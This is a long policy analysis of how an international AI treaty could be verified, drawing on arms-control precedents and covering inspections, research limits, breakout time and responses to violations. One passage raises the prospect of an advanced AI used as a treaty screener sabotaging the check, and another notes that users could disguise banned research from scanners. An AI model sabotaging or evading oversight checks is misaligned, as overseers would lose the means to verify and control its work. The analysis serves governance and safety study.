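No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Requesting one means publicly accusing another member of cheating. If inspectors find nothing, they embarrass the accuser and help to clear a suspect who may have hidden the evidence well. The suspect can also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The nuclear treaties avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, which it could use without accusing anyone. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in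 2020. An AI agreement would probably need a quota of routine inspections even if it also allowed challenge inspections.

### Measuring how strict inspections are

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms agreements from an Uppsala University database on a scale of 0 to 100, based on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Two features have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections start automatically or the host can delay them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for monitoring by satellites and other national means count for less.

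START scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but because there were exceptions, Wan and colleagues attribute the scores more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them. Agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

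The researchers chose the weights behind the ranking, so a two-point lead means little. The score also measures an agreement's provisions, so a right that members never use can count as much as one they use every month. For AI, the researchers expect governments to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for checks more readily than deep access to systems or training data. Deep access is one of the two most heavily weighted features in their score, so the likely AI agreement would be fairly weak by this measure.

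A companion study, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These counts are rough because the study's examples don't all fit its categories. Its strictest category requires access for an independent body, but the examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other, and the SALT talks, which produced no inspections.

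The companion study also concludes that strict verification needs countries to trust each other when they are very vulnerable to one another. Coe and Vaynman's account of the INF talks suggests that less trust is needed if the checks expose fewer secrets. Negotiators had found such checks by 1987, although neither side trusted the other much.

### Iraq after 1991

UN inspectors had much wider rights in Iraq after the Gulf War than either superpower ever gave the other, because Iraq had lost the war and could not bargain over the terms. Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years. Inspectors learned about these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspections.

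Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam feared for his own safety. The Special Security Office had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but anyone who toured them would learn how to reach him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, security offices and similar sites.

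Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's earlier deceptions, but American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that it was wrong. To prove that it had no hidden weapons, Iraq would have had to give the American government, which wanted to remove Saddam, the means to do so.

China and Russia could face a similar problem if a data centre that trained AI models also ran surveillance for the security services that protect their leaders. Inspectors might have no interest in the surveillance, but the host would have to assume that some did. An AI agreement should therefore let a host close a room to inspectors without this counting as proof of guilt, as long as the host answers their question another way.

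### Spying, doubt and the demand for more access

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the first government's fear of spying. AI adds to the difficulty because software that helps inspectors find a forbidden training run can also infer other secrets from the same data. A list of chip failures, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's military computing is. The host must also consider what better software could extract from stored data years later.

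The history fits this argument only partly. Iraq is the clearest case, since the United States kept demanding more access and Iraq kept resisting. In the test-ban talks, though, American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, while the Soviet offer went from three to none. Doubt influenced domestic critics more than the official American request. Daley cites their argument that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents of the treaty could assume the worst. The INF negotiators escaped the cycle by reducing access and accepting the remaining doubt.

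Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors would learn whether the host was complying and as little else as possible, and the host could check what their equipment had collected, kept and disclosed. The neutron detector used in INF inspections similarly showed whether a missile was the banned type. A promise of good behaviour from inspectors would protect secrets much less. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and both governments quietly accepted this, according to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

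Vaynman's article also shows that a filter can remove extra information, such as the design of a permitted missile, but cannot help when the information needed to check compliance is itself the secret. If an agreement requires a state to say where its bases are, it also gives the other side a list of targets. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with the location and size of military data centres. It might have less difficulty with the work done in them, because inspectors need to know only whether the chips were used for forbidden training.

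Inspectors can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they can keep changing the question. Suppose a military data centre used between 0 and 1,023 units of computing last month, and inspectors may ask whether the figure was below any number they choose. Each answer can halve the range, so ten answers are enough to reveal the exact figure. An agreement would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask it. Daley wants researchers to test what leaks when inspectors repeat questions or combine the answers with other data. He notes that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

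A filter has drawbacks for the inspecting side too. To prove that its equipment collects only the agreed data, it may have to show the host how the equipment works, which could help the host deceive it. It would also be hard to act on a result of "inconsistent" with no details. The inspecting side could not explain the problem to its allies, and an innocent host could not clear its name without revealing more. Filters are useful for routine visits, where most results should be reassuring, but an agreement would still need managed access for bad results. Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

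### A sample clause for a military data hall

Suppose a declared data centre has a separate hall for military work that holds 200 racks of 32 H100s each. The clause below adapts terms from the nuclear and chemical treaties. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Inspectors shall determine whether the number of AI chips in the hall matches the declaration, and whether any of them did undeclared training in the past year. They shall not ask what else the chips did.
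2. Each party may visit the military halls of each other party six times a year, and may save unused visits for up to two years. The host shall not refuse a visit within this quota.
3. Inspectors shall name the site when they arrive in the country, and the host shall take them there within 12 hours. Once they have named it, no chip or storage device shall leave the site until the visit ends.
4. Each team shall have eight members, four of them from countries outside the agreement. A party may remove names from another's list of inspectors once a year, but not after a team has arrived.
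5. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and close any room that cannot supply 16 kilowatts to computers. If it closes another room, it shall offer a different way to answer the questions in paragraph 1 within 24 hours.
6. Sealed meters shall record the power use of every rack. Inspectors shall choose 20 racks by lot, and a device that both sides have examined shall check their records and report only "consistent" or "inconsistent". The records shall stay in the hall under both sides' seals, and the host shall erase them after a year unless someone has disputed a result.
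7. Both team leaders shall sign one report and may record disagreements in it.

With four parties, each host could receive 18 visits a year, the same as under New START. The meters are needed because a host could stop a forbidden run during the 12 hours in paragraph 3. Inspectors would check the past year's records, so what the chips were doing that day would matter much less.

The random choice in paragraph 6 is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If 20 of the 200 racks had done secret training, inspectors would have an 89% chance of choosing at least one of them. At 40% of peak speed, those racks would take about 45 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Two racks would take about 15 months to reach it, but inspectors would have only a 19% chance of choosing at least one of them in a single visit. Four separate draws while the records still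 showed the training would raise this to 57%. All these figures assume that the meters always recognise training.

### What each government would contest

The United States would probably object first to paragraph 2. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, although the convention gives the host country no such right. The United States would want the same right to refuse here, and if it got one, so would every other country. The companies that own the buildings would also oppose paragraph 4, because Chinese inspectors would walk past equipment that competitors would like to see. The Constitution protects private owners against unreasonable searches, so Congress would need to provide for warrants that a judge could issue within hours.

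China would probably dispute the equal quota. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so Beijing could argue that the United States should receive five times as many visits. It could also argue that visits by British inspectors were in effect American visits, because the two countries share intelligence so closely. China's record suggests that it would resist challenge inspections even more than routine ones. When governments negotiated the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996, China pushed to make on-site inspections hard to approve, and the treaty requires 30 votes out of 51 to approve one. The team rules in paragraph 4 would need particular care, because Beijing would expect some of the American inspectors to work for the CIA.

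Russia has little AI computing, so 18 visits a year might mean seeing the same few halls repeatedly. Moscow would want fewer visits on its own territory and the full number in the United States, as a matter of equal status. It might also revive the Soviet idea of shared control and ask for a say in every decision made by whatever body keeps the inspectors' lists. Like Khrushchev, Putin may have more reason to fear that inspectors will discover how little Russia has than that they will steal advanced methods.

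Britain would have the fewest objections in principle, but it could not accept the clause without the United States. British military computers may hold American secrets, so Britain would need American consent before Russian or Chinese inspectors entered. It would also want to reject any Russian inspector it suspected of working for the intelligence services it accuses of sabotage, and paragraph 4 would let Russia propose new names every year.

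Britain has experience of testing such terms. Around 1990 it held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, which helped persuade other governments that managed access could protect secrets. Daley recommends similar trials for AI, in short cycles, before governments commit to fixed positions. A trial in a British data hall with invented secrets could show how much inspectors learned beyond what they came to check, without any government having to open a real military site.

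## Checking limits on AI research

Inspectors could account for every AI chip in a country and still miss a new method that lets a hundred chips do the work of a thousand. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research as well as computing power. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limiting computing power alone would fail.

Algorithms improve steadily and sometimes in jumps, so any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. After another advance of that size, about 140 H100 chips could do what had taken 1,000, and a hidden site would need much less power and cooling. Inspectors might get little warning of such an advance. Researchers might also find a different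 approach to AI that needs very few chips, in which case counting chips would achieve little.

### Banned, monitored and free research

The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better chip manufacturing. An international office, with a representative from each party, would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on particular applications would remain unrestricted.

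The ban would clearly cover a new method that trained general-purpose models with a third of the compute, but not a program that reads medical scans. The draft does not list what the office should monitor. Safety research that changes how a general-purpose model is trained is a likely candidate, because the same change might make the model more capable. For example, researchers interested in safety helped develop ways of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which companies then used to make chatbots far more useful.

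The boundary would be hard to draw in advance. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Translation is a particular application, so an office applying the draft's rules might well have left the project alone until the results were public. Another advance, FlashAttention, rearranges an existing calculation so that chips spend less time moving data, without changing the mathematical result. Officials would have to decide whether such work was research or ordinary software maintenance.

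In Gan's model, voluntary cooperation lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it, which is a good reason to leave safety research unrestricted. But inspectors could verify safety research only if they could tell it apart from research that makes models more capable.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check a ban on some AI research, without settling which research should be banned. How they could check it depends largely on how many chips and people the banned research needs.

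### How little a new idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. About half of the innovations could have been developed on hardware no faster than 8 Nvidia H100 chips.

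The table gives four examples. The last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Innovation | What it does | Speed of the original hardware | Time to repeat the published experiments on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments of words | 1/40 of an H100 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | Lets a network relate all parts of a text to one another | 1/12 of an H100 | 3.5 hours |
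| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 2.5 H100s | About 2 days |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | 50 H100s | Needs more chips, but almost no computing |

Eight H100s use roughly eight kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. The compute figures for published experiments leave out failed attempts, so the true totals were higher. But even ten times the compute in the transformer paper would take eight H100s only a day and a half.

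Inspectors have a better chance at the next stage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers have to test them with more compute. Barnett found that the compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue, by 2028 a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, as much compute as the smallest training run that the draft treaty forbids. A purchase of that many chips should show up in chip records, although the building that houses them could still look like a hotel from the air.

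Barnett's data come from a period when leading developers had plenty of compute. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The study also leaves out post-training and anything companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, so it may understate what frontier research requires.

The number of people involved is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to build a frontier model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people would need monitoring under a treaty. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field,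 so a slightly broader definition of who needs monitoring would cover a whole profession.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists eight mechanisms for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, five for the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. A few are not really checks, such as having leaders announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it.

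Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government caught hiding a laboratory might never pay a fine, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to fund the rewards. Scher and colleagues warn that states might see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect. Their draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any employment contract that would silence them.

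Inspectors could interview people who used to do the banned research, as Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can interview staff at a chemical plant. The draft allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment by foreign inspectors, but a Russian engineer would be unlikely to describe a secret state project in front of a Russian official.

The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Every member of an executive council must approve each inspection. The council starts with only the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own laboratories.

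An AI system could screen all code and research documents at declared organisations and report to inspectors only whether it had found a forbidden method. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs. AI screening would expose fewer secrets than human review, but inspectors would need proof that the organisation had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system. If the system was an advanced AI, inspectors would also have to consider whether it might sabotage the check.

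Auditors stationed at the companies would see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, though they inspect only their own country's plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses bank supervisors as the precedent for the outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit. OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee-like access, in order to protect intellectual property.

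An outside review of Anthropic shows both the value and the risk of such access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff over 11 weeks in autumn 2026. It found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from what METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

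The company had invited METR, which is based in the same country. A Chinese auditor would need to see much the same evidence, and the company could not filter out its new methods, because the auditor would be there to check them.

A cheaper option is to have several employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. American company heads already sign similar statements about their accounts and can go to prison for lying. The statements would deter an ordinary company, but a government running a secret project could order its staff to sign.

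Inspectors could review the code of large training runs on declared chips for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. A covert team might develop a new method on 16 hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it used that method to train a large model on a monitored cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for the medium-sized runs that their draft allows. This would spare officials from predicting which new methods are dangerous. The list would not help against a government that also had a large secret data centre.

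The non-proliferation mechanisms would prevent anyone from building or copying AI that can do AI research. For example, a treaty could require that no more than 5% of a model's training data be computer code and that the model score below a ceiling on tests of research skill. Scher points out that no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that company security would probably not stop a determined state from stealing the model's weights. The ceiling would also come late, since the leading companies already use AI heavily in their research.

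### When AI does the research

In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. But METR has since estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Both figures are uncertain, and the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

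METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This supports the case for restricting research, since a cap on training runs would not directly limit using existing models to do research.

People still direct the research at Anthropic, and AI mainly assists them. In informal polls, staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even a smaller gain would make a covert project harder to discover, because it would need fewer people. If each member had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% with 200 members. If AI allowed 20 people to do the same work, the chance would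 fall to 18%.

Fully automating AI research would remove most of the people who might reveal a secret project, but the project would still need chips to run the AI researchers and test their ideas. Nobody has established publicly how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow such research. If that is the main constraint, even an automated project will need a large cluster. Otherwise, a few well-hidden chips and a stolen model could be enough for dangerous progress.

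Automating research also lets inspectors monitor the AI systems that do it. Recording everything an AI system reads and writes raises far fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a scientist. Companies already scan their models' work for attempts to make biological weapons, and could scan it for banned AI research too. But users could disguise the research, and running a model takes so few chips that the scanning would have to cover nearly every cluster.

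Amodei has proposed a more limited rule that would make developers wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the wait could be 60 to 90 days under an outline for US legislation he published on 30 November. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

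An international version of the proposed wait would be easier to define than a research ban, because it would apply to one model for a fixed time. But inspectors would have to read the model's logs and, because safety work is exempt, separate safety research from other research. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed wait is too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A sufficient length is hard to determine. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for predicting what happens when each AI system designs a better one.

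### What rivals have verified before

Governments have often restricted research, but usually only their own. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this "born secret" principle violates the right to free speech. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

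Keeping research secret withholds knowledge from rivals but does not assure them that the work has stopped. It can even alert them to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Some people have proposed a similar monopoly for advanced AI research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that it would face some of the same obstacles.

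Past agreements between rivals mostly limited experiments that outsiders could see. The 1963 test ban did not restrict work in weapons laboratories. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the development of certain missile defences, but the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban applied only from field testing onward. The ban did not cover earlier work, partly because neither side could verify what happened in the other's laboratories.

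Britain, the United States and Russia came closest to checking research itself. In September 1992, after Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, the three countries agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. They made some visits over the next two years, but the arrangement broke down in a dispute over access to military sites. No rival powers appear to have kept a working system for verifying a ban on research.

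### Science, surveillance and lost benefits

The draft treaty forbids people to do, fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues point out that scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But the biologists wrote those rules themselves, whereas an AI treaty would impose rules by law on many researchers who would disagree with them.

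Employees of AI companies who want the option of slowing AI progress say in their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the tools to control its pace do not yet exist. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach over panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

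Some of the mechanisms would intrude deeply into researchers' lives. Those listed by Scher and colleagues include software that records what researchers do on work computers, secure offices where phones are banned, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that governments would use such measures for repression by arguing that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is serious, but it will persuade only people who think superintelligence is coming soon and that the treaty could stop it. Researchers in authoritarian countries, meanwhile, would face the extra surveillance immediately.

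A ban would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would exempt existing models and specialised work, but better general methods often lead to better specialised ones. Barnett accepts that limits on algorithmic progress would delay the benefits along with the risks. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Some scientists would probably contribute to that drop by giving up lawful projects because they were unsure what the ban covered.

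### Which governments would find it hardest

A research ban would be harder to accept than a compute cap for the United States, China and Britain, and probably for Russia too. It applies to people as well as machines, its boundary is vague, and each government would have good reason to doubt that the others were complying. A limit on how fast AI improves itself should be somewhat easier to accept. Amodei ranks it as harder to agree on than joint testing but easier than slowing AI development in general, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*. He thinks slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast progress would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War limits on missile numbers.

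The United States would have the greatest legal difficulty. Besides the free-speech problem, competition law might prohibit companies from agreeing among themselves to slow their research, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, so they would need the government's help. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. But American officials would also worry that whistleblowers and journalists would expose American violations while Chinese violations stayed hidden.

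China would find it easier to enforce a ban at home, but it might have more to lose. Its developers have fewer chips, so they depend more on better algorithms. Barnett thinks export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China. A research ban could slow it, so Beijing would want a great deal in return. Beijing would also have to let foreigners question Chinese scientists and offer them asylum, which would be harder to accept than letting foreigners count chips.

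Britain would lose more from a limit on research than from a compute cap, because it has few chips but strong universities and Google DeepMind. Russia would give up little frontier research under either kind of limit. It would mostly object to foreign contact with its experts, though it has accepted some in the past. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, partly so that they would not sell their skills. Russia withdrew from the centre in 2015.

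All four governments would find it easier to accept a rule that covered only the methods used in large, monitored training runs. Inspectors would review code at sites they were already visiting, and scientists could go on publishing and talking to colleagues without foreign supervision. Like the ban on developing missile defences, the rule would apply only once an idea moved from the laboratory to a large test. Small-scale research would remain unchecked, and the rule would protect the parties less as AI became able to do more with small experiments.

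## Responding to violations and keeping the agreement alive

Even when verification shows that a rival is probably cheating, someone still has to stop the violation. With AI, there may be only weeks to do so, because a state that finishes training a forbidden model can copy it and hide the copies.

### From suspicion to decision

Arms-control disputes often start with a private question. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission where each could ask about the other's suspicious activities without publicly accusing it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins in much the same way but with tighter deadlines. The suspected government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unconvincing, the treaty's executive council can call a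 challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

The draft sets no deadline for some of these steps. The table fills the gaps with fairly optimistic assumptions.

| Step | Time taken | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected state explains itself | 5 days | 5 |
| Council approves an inspection | 2 days (assumed) | 7 |
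| Inspectors enter the site | 1 day | 8 |
| Inspectors examine it and report | 7 days (assumed) | 15 |
| Governments choose a response | 7 days (assumed) | 22 |

Past disputes took far longer to resolve. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States could wait six years because one radar could not defend the Soviet Union against thousands of warheads.

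It is also unclear who could rule that a great power had broken the agreement. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, stopping a case early. Excluding the accused from the vote would not help much in a group of four. If the other three all had to agree, Britain could protect the United States and Russia could protect China. If two votes were enough, the United States and Britain could find China or Russia in violation whenever they liked, and China and Russia could do the same to them. The UN Security Council could not settle it either, because all four governments have a veto there.

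The agreement would probably work better if inspectors reported only what they found, such as 12,000 undeclared chips in a particular building, and each government chose its own response from a list in the treaty. The draft already allows something similar. Its technical body gives everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing, and any party may act on credible evidence, with the council reviewing the action. So in practice, a great power's main rival would decide whether to punish it.

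### Breakout time

The time available for all this depends on breakout time. For the training stage, the calculation is:

breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 take about 290 days. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive capability would need, so the table also shows 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4. The last column assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year.

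| H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Same capability as 10²⁶ FLOP today, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 4 years | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 14 days | 8 hours |

Suppose a state starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips and a rival complains on the first day. After a 22-day process, the response would have a week to take effect before training ended. With 10,000 chips, it would have almost nine months. Breakout would take somewhat longer than training, because the state would also have to refine, test and deploy the model.

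At a declared site, governments would probably spend more time deciding what to do about a violation than detecting it. In simulations, most undisguised training could be identified from power meter readings within minutes. If a host expelled the inspectors, the other governments would know immediately.

Hidden sites are much harder. In the earlier example, three weak sources together gave about a 50% chance of finding a covert project within a year. Governments would have to find a 100,000-chip project in the first week of training, and at that rate they would have only about a 1% chance. If the sources also covered the 18 months in which the state bought the chips and prepared the building, the chance would rise to about 65%. Governments should therefore respond to an undeclared cluster as soon as they find it, without waiting for proof that it is training a forbidden model.

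Responding after the violator has trained a model would achieve much less, because the model's weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights stored in 8 bits each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes. Inspectors could seize every chip in the data center and still not know how many copies had left it. The violator would need other chips to run the model, so seizing the hardware would limit the damage but not undo it.

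### The Iran deal

In 2015 all four governments, along with France, Germany and the European Union, agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The negotiators designed these limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year, so that other countries could detect a breakout and respond. The agreement therefore allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and required it to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300.

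Negotiators could work backwards in the same way for AI. For a state to need at least a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, it could have no more than about 7,900 H100-equivalents available for a breakout. A year later, after a threefold gain in efficiency, the limit would have to fall to about 2,600. China has an estimated 2.8 million, which could in theory perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day.

No government would scrap more than 99% of its chips, so the delay would have to come from how governments install them. Chips in small groups with slow connections between them cannot easily train one large model. A state that wanted to train one would have to rewire the chips in view of the inspectors' cameras, and if that took two months, the other states would have two months' warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying existing chips and their supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade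 or more, but they prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using AI.

The Iran deal also got around the veto. Iran could keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 24 days, but five of the eight members of a joint commission could order it to let them in, so Russia and China could not help Iran keep them out. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a member complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single one could bring the sanctions back over the others' objections.

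An AI agreement could copy this reversed veto, so that benefits such as chip sales or lower tariffs would lapse after a complaint unless every party voted to continue them. However, a government that regretted the deal could end the benefits with a flimsy accusation. Great powers might also ignore the result. When Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, Russia and China declared the step invalid. The 24-day delay would be far too long for AI, because an operator can wipe a computer in minutes, whereas traces of uranium can remain in a building for years.

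The deal failed despite the long breakout time. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that the United States withdrew in May 2018 although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at a week or two. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### Choosing a response

Governments could respond to a violation of an AI agreement in several ways, but the fast responses are more dangerous than the slow ones.

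| Response | How soon it could slow the violator | Main weakness against a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the violation | It would not, but it could remove the violator's advantage | Restarts the race |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Hurt both sides |
| Cutting off new chips | A few years, as old chips become obsolete | Works much better against China than against the United States |
| Sabotage | Days or weeks | May only delay the project |
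| Military attack | Hours | Could start a nuclear war |

Matching a violation is the easiest threat to believe, because a government gains something by carrying it out. If one party trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the others could each do the same. This would remove much of the reward for cheating if the violator wanted an advantage over its rivals. But if the main danger is losing control of AI, matching makes it worse by creating more forbidden models. The threat would also mean little coming from Britain or Russia, which have few chips.

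Economic pressure would rarely work fast enough to stop a breakout. Years of Western sanctions have not made Russia leave Ukraine. The United States and its partners could cut China off from foreign chips, but China would keep the ones it had and could go on making its own. China could withhold rare earths from the United States, but that would hurt many industries before it slowed a training run.

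To act faster, Scher and colleagues would allow chips with a remote off switch, which the council could use if it could not verify compliance. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other control such a switch alone, and if both had to agree, the violator would refuse. Governments would probably also reject a safer version in which every party had to renew permission for the chips each month, because any party could then shut down the others' hospitals and banks by refusing.

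The draft treaty also authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. An attacking state would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A great power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after someone had bombed its data centres.

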